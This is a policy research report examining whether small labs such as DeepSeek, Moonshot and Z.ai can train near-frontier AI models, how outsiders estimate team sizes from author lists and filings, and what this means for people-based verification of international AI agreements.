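# Small teams that trained near-frontier AI models, and what they show about how widely the know-how has spread

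## What claim do the small teams put to the test?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Large companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build most of them, but some much smaller organisations have produced near-frontier models, which match the best model from at most about a year earlier on a broad measure of capability. The best known of these organisations is DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory. In this report, a lean lab is an organisation whose model-building staff number in the low hundreds or fewer.

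Some researchers want governments to agree on limits to AI development, and any such agreement needs a way to detect violations. One approach, people-based verification, relies on whistleblowers, interviews, and intelligence about specialists. It depends on the claim that training a frontier model takes many specialists from a small world population, so a secret project would leave witnesses. A project's human trail is everyone who knows enough to reveal it, deliberately or not. If a few dozen people can do the work, that trail may include very few people.

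### How developers make a frontier model

A language model uses a huge set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers set the weights in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, and software adjusts the weights to make the right word more likely. In post-training, developers make this general predictor useful by training it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then having it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning).

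All this takes far more arithmetic than ordinary computers can manage, so developers connect thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, into clusters inside data centres. They measure the work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They calculate, on assumptions they call optimistic, that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, training R1 would take eight years on 16 chips, or two months on nearly 800, not counting experiments or failed runs.

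As for the staff, Heath (2025), in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, interviewed David Luan, who had led research and engineering at OpenAI and then Google's language-model effort, and who at the time ran a research lab at Amazon. Luan mentioned people who work on pre-training, on supervised fine-tuning, on reinforcement learning, and on making the model run fast. Their jobs do not separate cleanly. In ordinary software one team can fix the save button while another builds the cloud storage. A frontier model is a single mass of weights, and each specialist's choices disturb everyone else's, sometimes unpredictably. Luan therefore thinks that extra people help less here than almost anywhere else, and he would take ten of the best over a hundred middling engineers. (He was also recruiting for a small team inside a very large company, so he had some reason to like this view.)

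That describes only the model builders. Somebody also has to buy, install and maintain the hardware, and how many people that takes depends on how the operator tries to hide. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that an evader who splits training across hundreds of small sites to avoid a conspicuous data centre needs a much larger workforce than one who builds a single cluster. Hiding the chips this way can therefore increase the number of people through whom the project could be discovered.

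### The concentration claim and its figures

An early version of the claim was about companies. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risk, urged governments to act while "only a few companies are capable of developing Frontier AI systems". Later writers made the claim about individuals instead. Several of these writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours an international halt to frontier development.

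Chips are easier to count than people are to watch, but inspectors have two reasons to watch people as well. The first is that they can start sooner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year, while many of the technical methods they review need years of development. The second is that some research needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models took fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing ideas at full scale takes many more chips, but the early work could go on almost anywhere, so inspectors who want to stop it have to look for the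 researchers.

The claim is tentative even within MIRI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call human expertise "a critical node", but they also list whether experts are a key node for governance as an open question.

The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues gives the fullest set of numbers. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and restricts research that could lead to superintelligence. Article IX sets out how to check the research ban, partly by interviewing researchers and monitoring where they work. In their notes on that article, Scher and colleagues argue that top researchers are few enough for governments to track a significant fraction of them.

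| Group | Estimate by Scher and colleagues | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | A remark by Luan |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, rounded up |
| Attendees at top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No source |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions to tens of millions | Users of AI and coding platforms, students of an online course |

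The estimate of 5,000 starts from six published lists of contributors: 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. These add up to 2,708, of which Google supplies 42 per cent. Anthropic and xAI publish no comparable detail, so Scher and colleagues rounded up to allow for them and for other capable companies. This allowance makes up almost half of the 5,000. Companies also differ in whom they credit, and a list for one model leaves out colleagues who worked on something else.

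None of this does much harm to an order-of-magnitude estimate. Whether the true number is 3,000 or 8,000 hardly matters to a government drawing up a watch list. A more important limitation is that the figure counts only people who already hold these jobs, and leaves out everyone who could do the work but is employed elsewhere.

There is much less evidence for the "hundreds" figure. Heath asked Luan how many people could conceive and build a frontier model as a whole. Luan said it depended on how generous one wanted to be, but he would trust "probably sub-150" people with a giant sum's worth of computing. He added another 500 or so who would be extremely valuable alongside them, and agreed that the total was probably under 1,000. This is a well-placed person's guess, made in conversation, and it is also a judgement about whom to trust. An executive about to commit a very expensive cluster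 will want somebody who has done it before, which rules out people without a track record who might well succeed if someone gave them the chips.

But in the same interview, Luan told Heath that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier, and that newcomers from physics or quantitative finance become useful very quickly when they work with a couple of experienced colleagues. The group may therefore be small at any one moment and still replace its members quickly. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, so a register of names from its first year would need constant additions unless the ban itself stopped newcomers from getting the experience Luan describes.

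Scher's 2026 paper puts the relevant population at "thousands or tens of thousands" and treats tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. The paper interprets the same 2025 estimates, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Scher adds that the number of people to watch stays limited only while humans remain the main drivers of AI research. Once AI systems can do that research, a covert project needs chips and very few experts.

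### Headcount and pool are different quantities

The estimates run from 150 to tens of thousands partly because their authors apply different standards of skill. But they are all estimates of the qualified pool, which is the number of people in the world who could usefully staff a frontier project. None gives the project headcount, which is the number of people one project needs.

The concentration claim requires both that a project needs many researchers and that few people are qualified. Scher and colleagues expect that a determined intelligence community would most likely notice a large effort with many researchers and chips, but they concede that a smaller effort, for example on an entirely different kind of machine intelligence, might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. That expectation depends on how many people a project needs, while their case for tracking individual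 researchers depends on how many people are qualified. Either condition can hold without the other. A project that needed 5,000 people would be hard to hide even if 100,000 were qualified, and a project of ten might go unnoticed even if only 500 were.

In a simple model, inspectors watch m people out of a pool of N, and a secret project recruits k people at random from that pool. The chance that it recruits nobody under watch is roughly (1 − m/N)ᵏ. Here m is 5,000, the estimated staff of the top companies, and the other numbers are illustrative.

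| Chance that the project avoids everyone on the watch list | Pool of 10,000 | Pool of 70,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Team of 200 | Practically zero | Under 1 in a million |
| Team of 20 | About 1 in a million | About 23 per cent |

A smaller team and a larger recruitment pool together give the project almost a one-in-four chance of avoiding the watch list, though neither is enough alone to defeat it. The model overstates the inspectors' chances by assuming random recruitment. A sensible government would deliberately choose people who are not on the list, and then the only question is whether enough capable people remain off it. The model also favours the inspectors by treating one watched recruit as a failure for the project, when somebody still has to notice that the recruit has changed jobs, or the recruit has to talk. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Verifying International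 Agreements on AI* that a state with enough compartmentalisation and loyalty might get all of its accomplices to lie.

Lean labs and outsiders weaken people-based verification in different ways. When a lean lab succeeds, it lowers the estimate of how many people a project needs. A smaller project has fewer potential whistleblowers, and fewer specialists go missing from their old jobs. When people who never worked at a frontier lab succeed, they raise the estimate of how many people are qualified. This doesn't weaken whistleblowing, because the team is no smaller, but it makes interviews and employment checks less effective, because inspectors no longer know whom to interview.

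A ban would also leave fewer people willing to take part. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If people dropped out in the same proportion, 50 to 500 of 5,000 specialists would remain. They would struggle to achieve much while scattered across many countries and employers, but a government that gathered them could staff a lean lab.

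### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence that a near-frontier model does not need a large project team would be one built by an organisation with a total staff in the low hundreds. That total would have to include the people who ran the cluster and prepared the data, as well as the core contributors (those the model's own report lists as central to building it). It would also have to include the staff of any parent company whose engineers did part of the work.

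The builders' backgrounds matter when judging how many people could train such a model. A small lab full of former OpenAI researchers shows that the work takes few people, but not how many others could do it. Luan's own career, from OpenAI to Google to a start-up called Adept and then to Amazon, is what we would expect if the same few experts kept moving between companies. A team of recent graduates who had never worked at a leading lab would be evidence of a wider pool.

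Failures need to be interpreted with the same care. Adept raised $450 million to build AI agents, and in 2024 Luan and most of the technical team left it for Amazon. Luan told Heath that he had expected each of the remaining research problems to require a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. Adept had the people but lacked the computing power, so its retreat supports controls on chips far more than it supports a watch list of researchers.

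Matching an existing model is also different from building a better one. When Scher calls the necessary skills rare, he means the skills to advance the frontier, and a small lab that reproduces last year's results has not shown that it has them. Such labs still matter, because DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the computing that the draft treaty would permit, so a secret project that merely repeated it would already be a serious breach.

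The hardest problem is that most failures go unseen. A laboratory that catches up with the leaders has good reason to announce it, but one that spends its money on a mediocre model may publish nothing and turn to other work. Five successes in six attempts would look much the same from outside as five in five hundred. A single success is enough to refute the claim that small teams cannot train near-frontier models, but it doesn't show how likely they are to succeed.

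Those odds matter to a government planning a secret project because they affect how many people it must let in on the secret. If a team of 150 has a 90 per cent chance of success, one team is enough, and few people could reveal the project. If the chance is 10 per cent, the government could run ten such teams independently, but that would involve 1,500 people and give only about a 65 per cent chance that at least one team succeeds. The existence of a handful of well-known small labs is consistent with either case.

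To tell them apart, researchers would need a list of attempts drawn up before anyone knew the results. It would include every organisation that, in a given year, had raised the money and obtained the chips for a near-frontier training run, with its staff numbers at the time. Researchers could then count how many of these organisations trained a near-frontier model. The list would still omit projects kept secret from the start.

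## How can outsiders tell how many people built a model?

AI labs rarely publish how many people worked on a model, so outsiders estimate the number from records made for other purposes, such as the credits in a technical report or the documents a company files before it sells shares. Some of these records omit people who worked on the model and others include people who didn't, so anyone using them needs to know whether each one is likely to overcount or undercount.

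### Author lists and contribution sections

Laboratories usually publish a technical report when they release a model, and most reports name the people involved, so outsiders can count them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, includes a table of these counts for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini to support its point that large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people.

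Developers of newer and smaller models publish similar lists. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) and *Kimi K2.5* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) name the people who built two models at Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory. Two Korean companies have done the same, SK Telecom in the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) and the start-up Upstage in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026). *K2-V2* (Tang, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) credits the builders of an open model that is unrelated to Moonshot's despite its name. The table below puts these counts beside RAND's three and the figure for GPT-5 from Scher and colleagues. The counts don't measure how good the models are.

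| Model | Core contributors | Everyone named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Not counted | 470 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | One list for all | 325 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | One list for all | 168 |
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | 25 | 60 |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 39 | 52 |
| K2-V2 | 23 | 38 |

These figures undercount potential whistleblowers. The RAND paper warns that such lists probably omit the people who build and maintain data centres, the employees of supplier companies, and colleagues who work on products. The GPT-4 row also leaves out Microsoft. OpenAI's report thanks Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, for designing and managing the infrastructure, but apparently doesn't name the engineers.

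Companies differ in whom they credit, as the RAND paper also notes, and their use of the title "core contributor" shows this clearly. Google gives the title to 57 per cent of the people it names and OpenAI to 30 per cent. At Google's rate, GPT-4 would have had about 163 core contributors instead of 85. *Atria Dawn* (Guo, Gui and colleagues, 2026) lists two project leads above 34 core contributors, while Moonshot puts everybody in a single alphabetical list. Definitions may also shift within one series of models. Of the 15 people whom Tang and colleagues credit as ordinary contributors to K2-V2, five are core contributors in the later *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026). They may have taken on bigger jobs, or the standard for the title may have dropped.

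It is easy to overcount the people in a report that sorts them by task, because the same person can appear under several headings. K2-V2's core section has 48 credits under headings such as data, training and evaluation, but they belong to only 23 people. In K2-Horizon, the three data headings hold 58 credits shared among 35 people, and the same person leads the data work for both pre-training and mid-training (a stage between pre-training and post-training). This repetition suggests that a small laboratory does not need a separate specialist for every job, so adding up the skills a project requires would exaggerate the number of people.

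Lists can also be too long. Upstage names 39 core contributors, one of whom is an academic, and 13 other people, 11 of whom are academics at universities in Korea and the United States. That leaves 40 company staff out of 52 names. The academics should be counted among the people who would know about the project, but they add little to an estimate of how many full-time staff it took.

Careful readers can count different numbers of contributors to the same model. Scher and colleagues counted 559 for Llama 3, while the RAND paper counted 529, perhaps because it excluded outside collaborators. A difference of 30 hardly matters for Meta, but it would matter for a laboratory the size of Upstage.

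### Filings, profiles and code

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to issue a prospectus, which normally gives the number of employees by function. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of language models, each issued one before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Headcounts in prospectuses are probably the most reliable available, because a company that misstates them risks legal action. But the category closest to model building is usually "research and development", which can also include the engineers who write the company's apps. A prospectus therefore tends to overstate the size of the training team, even though it may leave out contractors. Only companies that try to go public issue one.

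Another official source covers private Chinese companies, which report each year how many employees they pay social insurance for. A public register generally shows the number. It can be very useful when a laboratory discloses little else, but it covers only one legal entity, and a laboratory may have several. A search under the laboratory's best-known name will miss researchers who work for a sister company or whose insurance is handled by an outside agency. Interns are often missing as well. The filing can therefore understate the laboratory's workforce and still exceed the number of people who trained the model, because it also counts staff such as accountants and receptionists.

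Job advertisements are a poor basis for a headcount. One advertisement may produce ten hires or none, and some companies leave old ones up to collect applications. Adding them together could mislead in either direction. The descriptions are more informative than the total, because an opening for someone who can keep thousands of chips working in step shows what the laboratory is short of. (Whether a burst of hiring could give away a secret project is a separate question.)

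Profiles on professional networks, mainly LinkedIn, give names, dates and previous employers, which the filings don't. They are therefore useful for judging whether a team came from the leading laboratories. But people write their own profiles and may take months to record that they have left a job, which inflates the count for companies with high turnover. A more serious error is the undercount in China, where LinkedIn closed its last local service in 2023 and many engineers have no profile. An analyst who used LinkedIn to compare an American laboratory with a Chinese one would underestimate the size of the Chinese team, and might take the low count as evidence that small teams can reach the frontier.

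Released code sometimes comes with a commit history, a log of every change, when it was made and which account made it. Laboratories often upload a finished copy in one go, so months of work by 30 engineers may appear under a single account. Many also publish the code that runs a model but not the code that trained it. Both practices make a count of accounts too low. The count can be too high if a project develops its software in the open, because volunteers with no link to the laboratory send in corrections.

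### The core team and the company

Prospectuses and insurance filings count employees, but most employees of a large AI company don't train models. Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, observes in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that core language-modelling teams stay small as the companies around them grow. He draws on off-the-record conversations with leaders of frontier laboratories, and notes that his advice on running these teams doesn't cover most of the leading companies' staff.

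Like Luan, Lambert finds that some of the work is hard to divide. A company does only a few large pre-training runs a year, and every proposed improvement has to fit into one of them. A few people settle the model's final design and choose its data, and enlarging that group usefully seems impossible to him. But extra people can collect data and write evaluations without constantly consulting everyone else, and many product decisions can go ahead independently of the modelling.

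Total headcount becomes a worse guide to the size of the modelling team as a company grows. Suppose a start-up with 100 employees has 40 people training its model. If it grows to 1,000, most of the new staff will probably work on products, sales and customer support, so assuming that 40 per cent still train models would badly overstate the team. The same mistake makes lean labs look more exceptional than they are. Much of the gap between the number of DeepSeek's researchers and OpenAI's entire payroll exists because OpenAI has a bigger business to run.

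Lambert's observation is hard to check because he doesn't say how small "small" is and his sources are anonymous. It is also hard to reconcile with Google's 712 core contributors to Gemini, though Google may use "core" much more loosely than he does, or its team may be an exception. Even with a small core team, a secret programme would need other people to gather the data and test the model, though it could do without a sales department. Its headcount would be somewhere between that of the core team and that of the whole company, but those two figures aren't enough to narrow it down further.

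A short author list is good evidence of a small team only if the people listed did the pre-training as well as the post-training. Tülu 3, an open model that Lambert helped to develop, has just over 20 authors. They worked on it from mid-July to 21 November 2024, used between 100 and 600 chips at a time and evaluated about 1,000 versions. But they did only the post-training, starting from Llama 3.1, which Meta had already pre-trained. Meta credits hundreds of people for that family of models.

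### Estimating who is missing from the lists

Two incomplete lists of people from the same laboratory can help estimate how many people are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish from one catch, put them back, and see how many turn up in a second catch. If most of the marked fish reappear, the second catch must have included most of the fish in the lake.

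Moonshot's reports can stand in for the two catches. The first version of *Kimi K2*, dated 28 July 2025, has 168 authors. *Kimi K2.5*, dated 2 February 2026, has 325, and 132 names are on both. The later list therefore includes 132 of the 168 people already known to have worked for the team, or 78.6 per cent. If it includes the same share of everybody, the full team is 325 divided by 0.786, which is about 414. With n₁ and n₂ for the number of names on each list and m for the number on both, the formula is

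N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 168 × 325 / 132 ≈ 414.

The lists contain 361 different people in total, so the estimate implies that about 53 others worked on the models without credit on either. The standard formula for sampling error gives a margin of about 25 people either way, but this accounts only for chance. It holds only if nobody joined or left between the reports, and if appearing on one list made a person neither more nor less likely to appear on the other. Moonshot's lists give good reason to doubt both conditions.

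Staff turnover alone could produce the 53 missing people. If each list was complete when Moonshot published it, the team had 168 members in July, then 36 left and 193 joined, which made 325 by February. Only 361 people ever worked on the two models, but the formula still returns 414. With arrivals alone, it would give the team's size in February, and with random departures alone, its size in July. When both happen, the result is too high for either date.

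Turnover of this sort is a real possibility. Cheon and colleagues put an asterisk by everyone whose affiliation had changed since the work on A.X K1, and ten of the 60 names have one. The list of names in the Kimi reports almost doubled in the six months between the first and the second.

Selective listing usually has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too low. Imagine a team of 300 in which 100 senior people are always credited, while each of the other 200 has a one-in-four chance of being credited on any given report. Two reports will then list about 150 people each, with about 112 on both. The formula gives roughly 200, a third too low, because the senior people appear on both lists and make them look nearly complete. No calculation from author lists can count people the laboratory never names, such as data-centre technicians.

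The estimate can also be too high if staff tend to specialise in one model or the other. Kimi K2.5 handles images as well as text, and Moonshot had published a separate vision model, Kimi-VL, earlier in 2025. Some of the 193 new names may belong to people who were already at the company in July, working on images. Some of the 36 people whose names disappeared may have stayed and moved to another project. If so, the lists overlap less than they would if they were independent, and the formula overestimates the number of staff.

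Names are also hard to match. *Kimi K2* lists a T.Y. Liu and *Kimi K2.5* a Tianyu Liu, who may be the same person, in which case the estimate falls to 411. The appendix to *Kimi K2.5* lists two people called Yi Yang, distinguished only by a Chinese character, and credits two of Moonshot's models as contributors alongside the humans. LLMpeople, an anonymous website, links 324 researchers to the report instead of 325, perhaps because it merged the two Yi Yangs. It also lists one Wei Wang at both Moonshot and Alibaba, who may be a researcher who changed jobs or two people who share a very common name. Errors like these barely change a total of several hundred, but they would matter a great deal to an inspector trying to track individuals.

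A third author list could improve the estimate. Moonshot published another report, *Kimi K3* (2026), in July 2026, and with three lists statisticians can use models that allow for people joining and leaving, provided that the company's rules for giving credit stay the same. Researchers could also compare an author list with a different kind of record from the same month, such as professional profiles. This removes most of the turnover problem, although senior staff may be more likely to appear in both. Pooling names over many papers, as studies of DeepSeek's authors have done, gives a fuller picture of who has worked at a laboratory but can overstate how many were there at once.

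For Moonshot, the 325 names on the later list are a safer guide than the 414. That count is enough to put the company at or beyond the upper edge of "low hundreds", the limit for a lean lab. The 168 names listed six months earlier would have put it well within that limit.

### What would remain if a laboratory went quiet

Laboratories choose to leave most of these traces. One that wanted to avoid attention could stop publishing reports and code, stay private so that it never needed a prospectus, recruit through personal contacts, and ask its staff not to update their online profiles. None of this would be hard, and it would remove the author lists on which nearly all the figures above depend.

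Social-insurance records would be harder to get rid of, because the law requires the payments and employees want their pensions. But the researchers could be registered as employees of a university or an unrelated company, and the register would then count them accurately without showing what they were working on. A government running a secret project could hide its researchers even more easily, because it controls the register.

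A developer that became secretive could not erase earlier public records. Old papers and saved copies of profiles would still show who had the relevant skills, and a researcher who had published every few months and then stopped would leave a visible gap. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb.

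An AI analyst would have a harder job than Flyorov, who noticed that a whole field had stopped publishing. Individual names drop off author lists all the time. An analyst comparing just the two Kimi reports would have 36 missing people to trace, from one laboratory in about six months, with no sign that any of them had gone into secret work. The analyst would also miss recruits straight out of university, because their names would never have been on a list.

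## Which small teams have come close to the frontier, and how close?

The small laboratories that have come closest are DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, which makes the GLM models), all of them Chinese. In 2026 most independent tests put their best models three to eight months behind the leaders, well within the one-year limit for a near-frontier model. But each laboratory has roughly 200 people or more. Teams of a few dozen have also trained large models from scratch, though there is no good evidence that any got as close.

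### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure a model's lag by finding when a leading model first reached the same score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts the time from the earliest date on which any proprietary model had at least that score to the lagging model's release.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was a little under six months behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Kimi K2.5 was released on 27 January 2026 and scored 148.2. OpenAI's GPT-5 had passed that level 173 days earlier, on 7 August 2025, with 150.0. Two leading models from earlier in 2025, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, had just missed it, with 147.3 and 147.4.

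A follower's lag behind the frontier grows every day until it releases a better model, so the size of the lag depends on when you measure it. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI averaged the daily lag of the best open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The average was four months, compared with three months in Epoch's earlier study of January 2023 to October 2025.

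The four-month average lag depends on a generous definition of catching up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When they required its central score to be higher instead, the average lag rose to six months.

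The stricter rule also has a problem, because tiny differences in score can change the measured lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April 2026 with a score of 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150.00, so on central scores it was eight months behind. If it had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5, and the lag could have been under five months, since the next model clearly above it was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. Epoch's uncertainty range for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1, so a difference of a tenth of a point isn't meaningful.

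Edwards and Emberson compare open models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing small teams with large ones, because Alibaba, a very large company, also publishes weights. The difference probably matters little here, since Moonshot and Z.ai made several of the highest-scoring open models of those months.

### The laboratories compared

Two of the lags in the table come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that model about as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2 as comparable to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The lag for Kimi K2.5 is calculated above. The FLOP figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and a dash marks a figure with no reliable source. The models listed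 are not always the laboratory's newest.

| Laboratory | Staff, and where the number comes from | Training compute or cost | Model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 199 names on the V3 report | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Moonshot | About 300, press reports; 325 names on the K2.5 report | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | About 6 months |
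| Z.ai | 883 in mid-2025, of whom 657 in R&D, prospectus | 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the older GLM-4.7 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Xiaomi | — | — | MiMo V2.5 Pro, April 2026 | About 5 months, if level with Kimi K2.6 |
| MiniMax | 385 in September 2025, about three-quarters in R&D, prospectus | — | M2, October 2025 | — |
| StepFun | — | — | Step 3.5 Flash, February 2026 | — |
| Mistral | Several hundred in the whole company, press reports | 3,000 H200 chips, for an unstated time | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | — |
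| Arcee | About 30, press reports | About $20 million for the whole project, press reports | Trinity Large, January 2026 | — |
| Allen Institute for AI | Several dozen names on the Olmo 3 report | About $2.75 million | Olmo 3 32B, November 2025 | — |

Only the Z.ai and MiniMax headcounts come from legal documents, and they include R&D staff who don't build models. MiniMax had about 284 people in R&D, which is close to the limit for a lean lab. Z.ai had more than twice as many. Unless most of them did not work on the models, Z.ai is a medium-sized lab, and its success is weaker evidence of what a small team can do.

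The evidence for Xiaomi, the phone maker, comes from a different index. *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports that Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro tied with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 54 points. Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind the frontier on Epoch's central scores, so Xiaomi's model may be too, though models that tie on one index may not tie on another. Xiaomi's AI staff also had a very large parent company behind them.

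The last five laboratories in the table all publish weights, so the lag of the best open model gives a rough lower limit on theirs. Edwards and Emberson tracked whichever open model was best on each day and found an average lag of four months over the first five months of 2026. Each of the five laboratories therefore had an average lag of at least four months on the same index over that period, and it could have been much longer.

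The true gap is probably much larger for Arcee, an American start-up. Arcee compared the base version of Trinity Large with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and claimed to match or beat it. But Llama 4 was already behind the leaders when Meta released it in April 2025, nine months before Trinity. This is still a remarkable achievement for about 30 people. The reported $20 million covers salaries, data and several smaller models as well as the final training run, and the company had never trained anything on that scale.

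The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, aims to let other researchers study the whole training process, so it publishes its data and code along with its weights. Its Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters (another word for weights), compared with about a trillion for Kimi K2.5. The institute estimates that training Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million, based on about eight weeks on 1,024 H100 chips at $2 per chip per hour. This excludes staff and earlier experiments.

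So the laboratories with the best evidence of a short lag employ hundreds of people, while the two smallest teams in the table have no such evidence. It would be easy to conclude that a project needs hundreds. But the smallest teams also had the least computing power. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters a model uses for each word fragment and by the number of fragments in its training data. For Trinity Large, with a reported 13 billion parameters in use and 17 trillion fragments, that gives

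6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 17 × 10¹² ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Kimi K2.5 took more than four times as much. These cases don't show whether 30 people with Moonshot's chips would have done as well as Moonshot, which a government planning a secret project would want to know.

### Why the estimates disagree

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also measured this gap on hacking tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns that the result applies only to cyber capabilities.

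The range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short problems, such as finding a flaw in a program, and the other is a set of simulated networks that a model has to attack by itself from start to finish. One of these, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did better on the short problems than on the long attacks. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them, and because a model may stall on one through poor planning rather than lack of hacking skill.

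Together with the other estimates, this gives four different lags for GLM-5.2.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Earlier model it matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, in yaroslavvb's calculation | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, long cyberattacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

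CAISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, as AISI did on its short problems. The American and British governments' results therefore agree when they test similar skills, and much of the spread in the table comes from what each test covers. The effect of test coverage is even clearer for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. When CAISI tested it in late 2025, it scored 93 per cent on one mathematics contest, slightly above GPT-5, which was three months older. It scored 56 per cent on fixing real software, well below the 67 per cent of Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older.

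Benchmark tuning probably accounts for some of the rest. Developers know which public tests their customers look at, and can train a model on similar problems until its score improves more than its general ability does. V4 Pro was about as good as models two months older by DeepSeek's own results, but eight months older by CAISI's evaluation. CAISI had committed to its tests beforehand, and some of them were private. On three public mathematics tests, V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, then the strongest model in the comparison. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

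But V4 Pro's eight-month lag also depends on how CAISI weighted its tests. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, two of which, cyber and abstract reasoning, had only one test each. V4 Pro did badly on both tests and on PortBench, and these three made up half the total weight of the nine tests it took. CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning by the time it assessed GLM-5.2 in July. GLM-5.2's shorter lag may therefore be partly due to the change in tests, especially as it scored slightly lower than V4 Pro on PortBench.

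Other comparisons of private and public tests also suggest that public ones overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may underrate open models, because people who run them often rent the models from outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured copy will score too low. That can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

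The sharpest disagreement concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third in the world, comparable to GPT-5.5, which was less than three months old. Jack Clark was suspicious. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, wrote that the model had a brittleness that suggested tuning to the benchmarks. (He is also a co-founder of Anthropic, one of Moonshot's competitors.)

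A week later, a joint British and American evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gave his suspicion some support. On a multi-step test called The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, built on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. K3 still did better than GLM-5.2. The evaluation doesn't estimate how many months K3 lags behind the best models.

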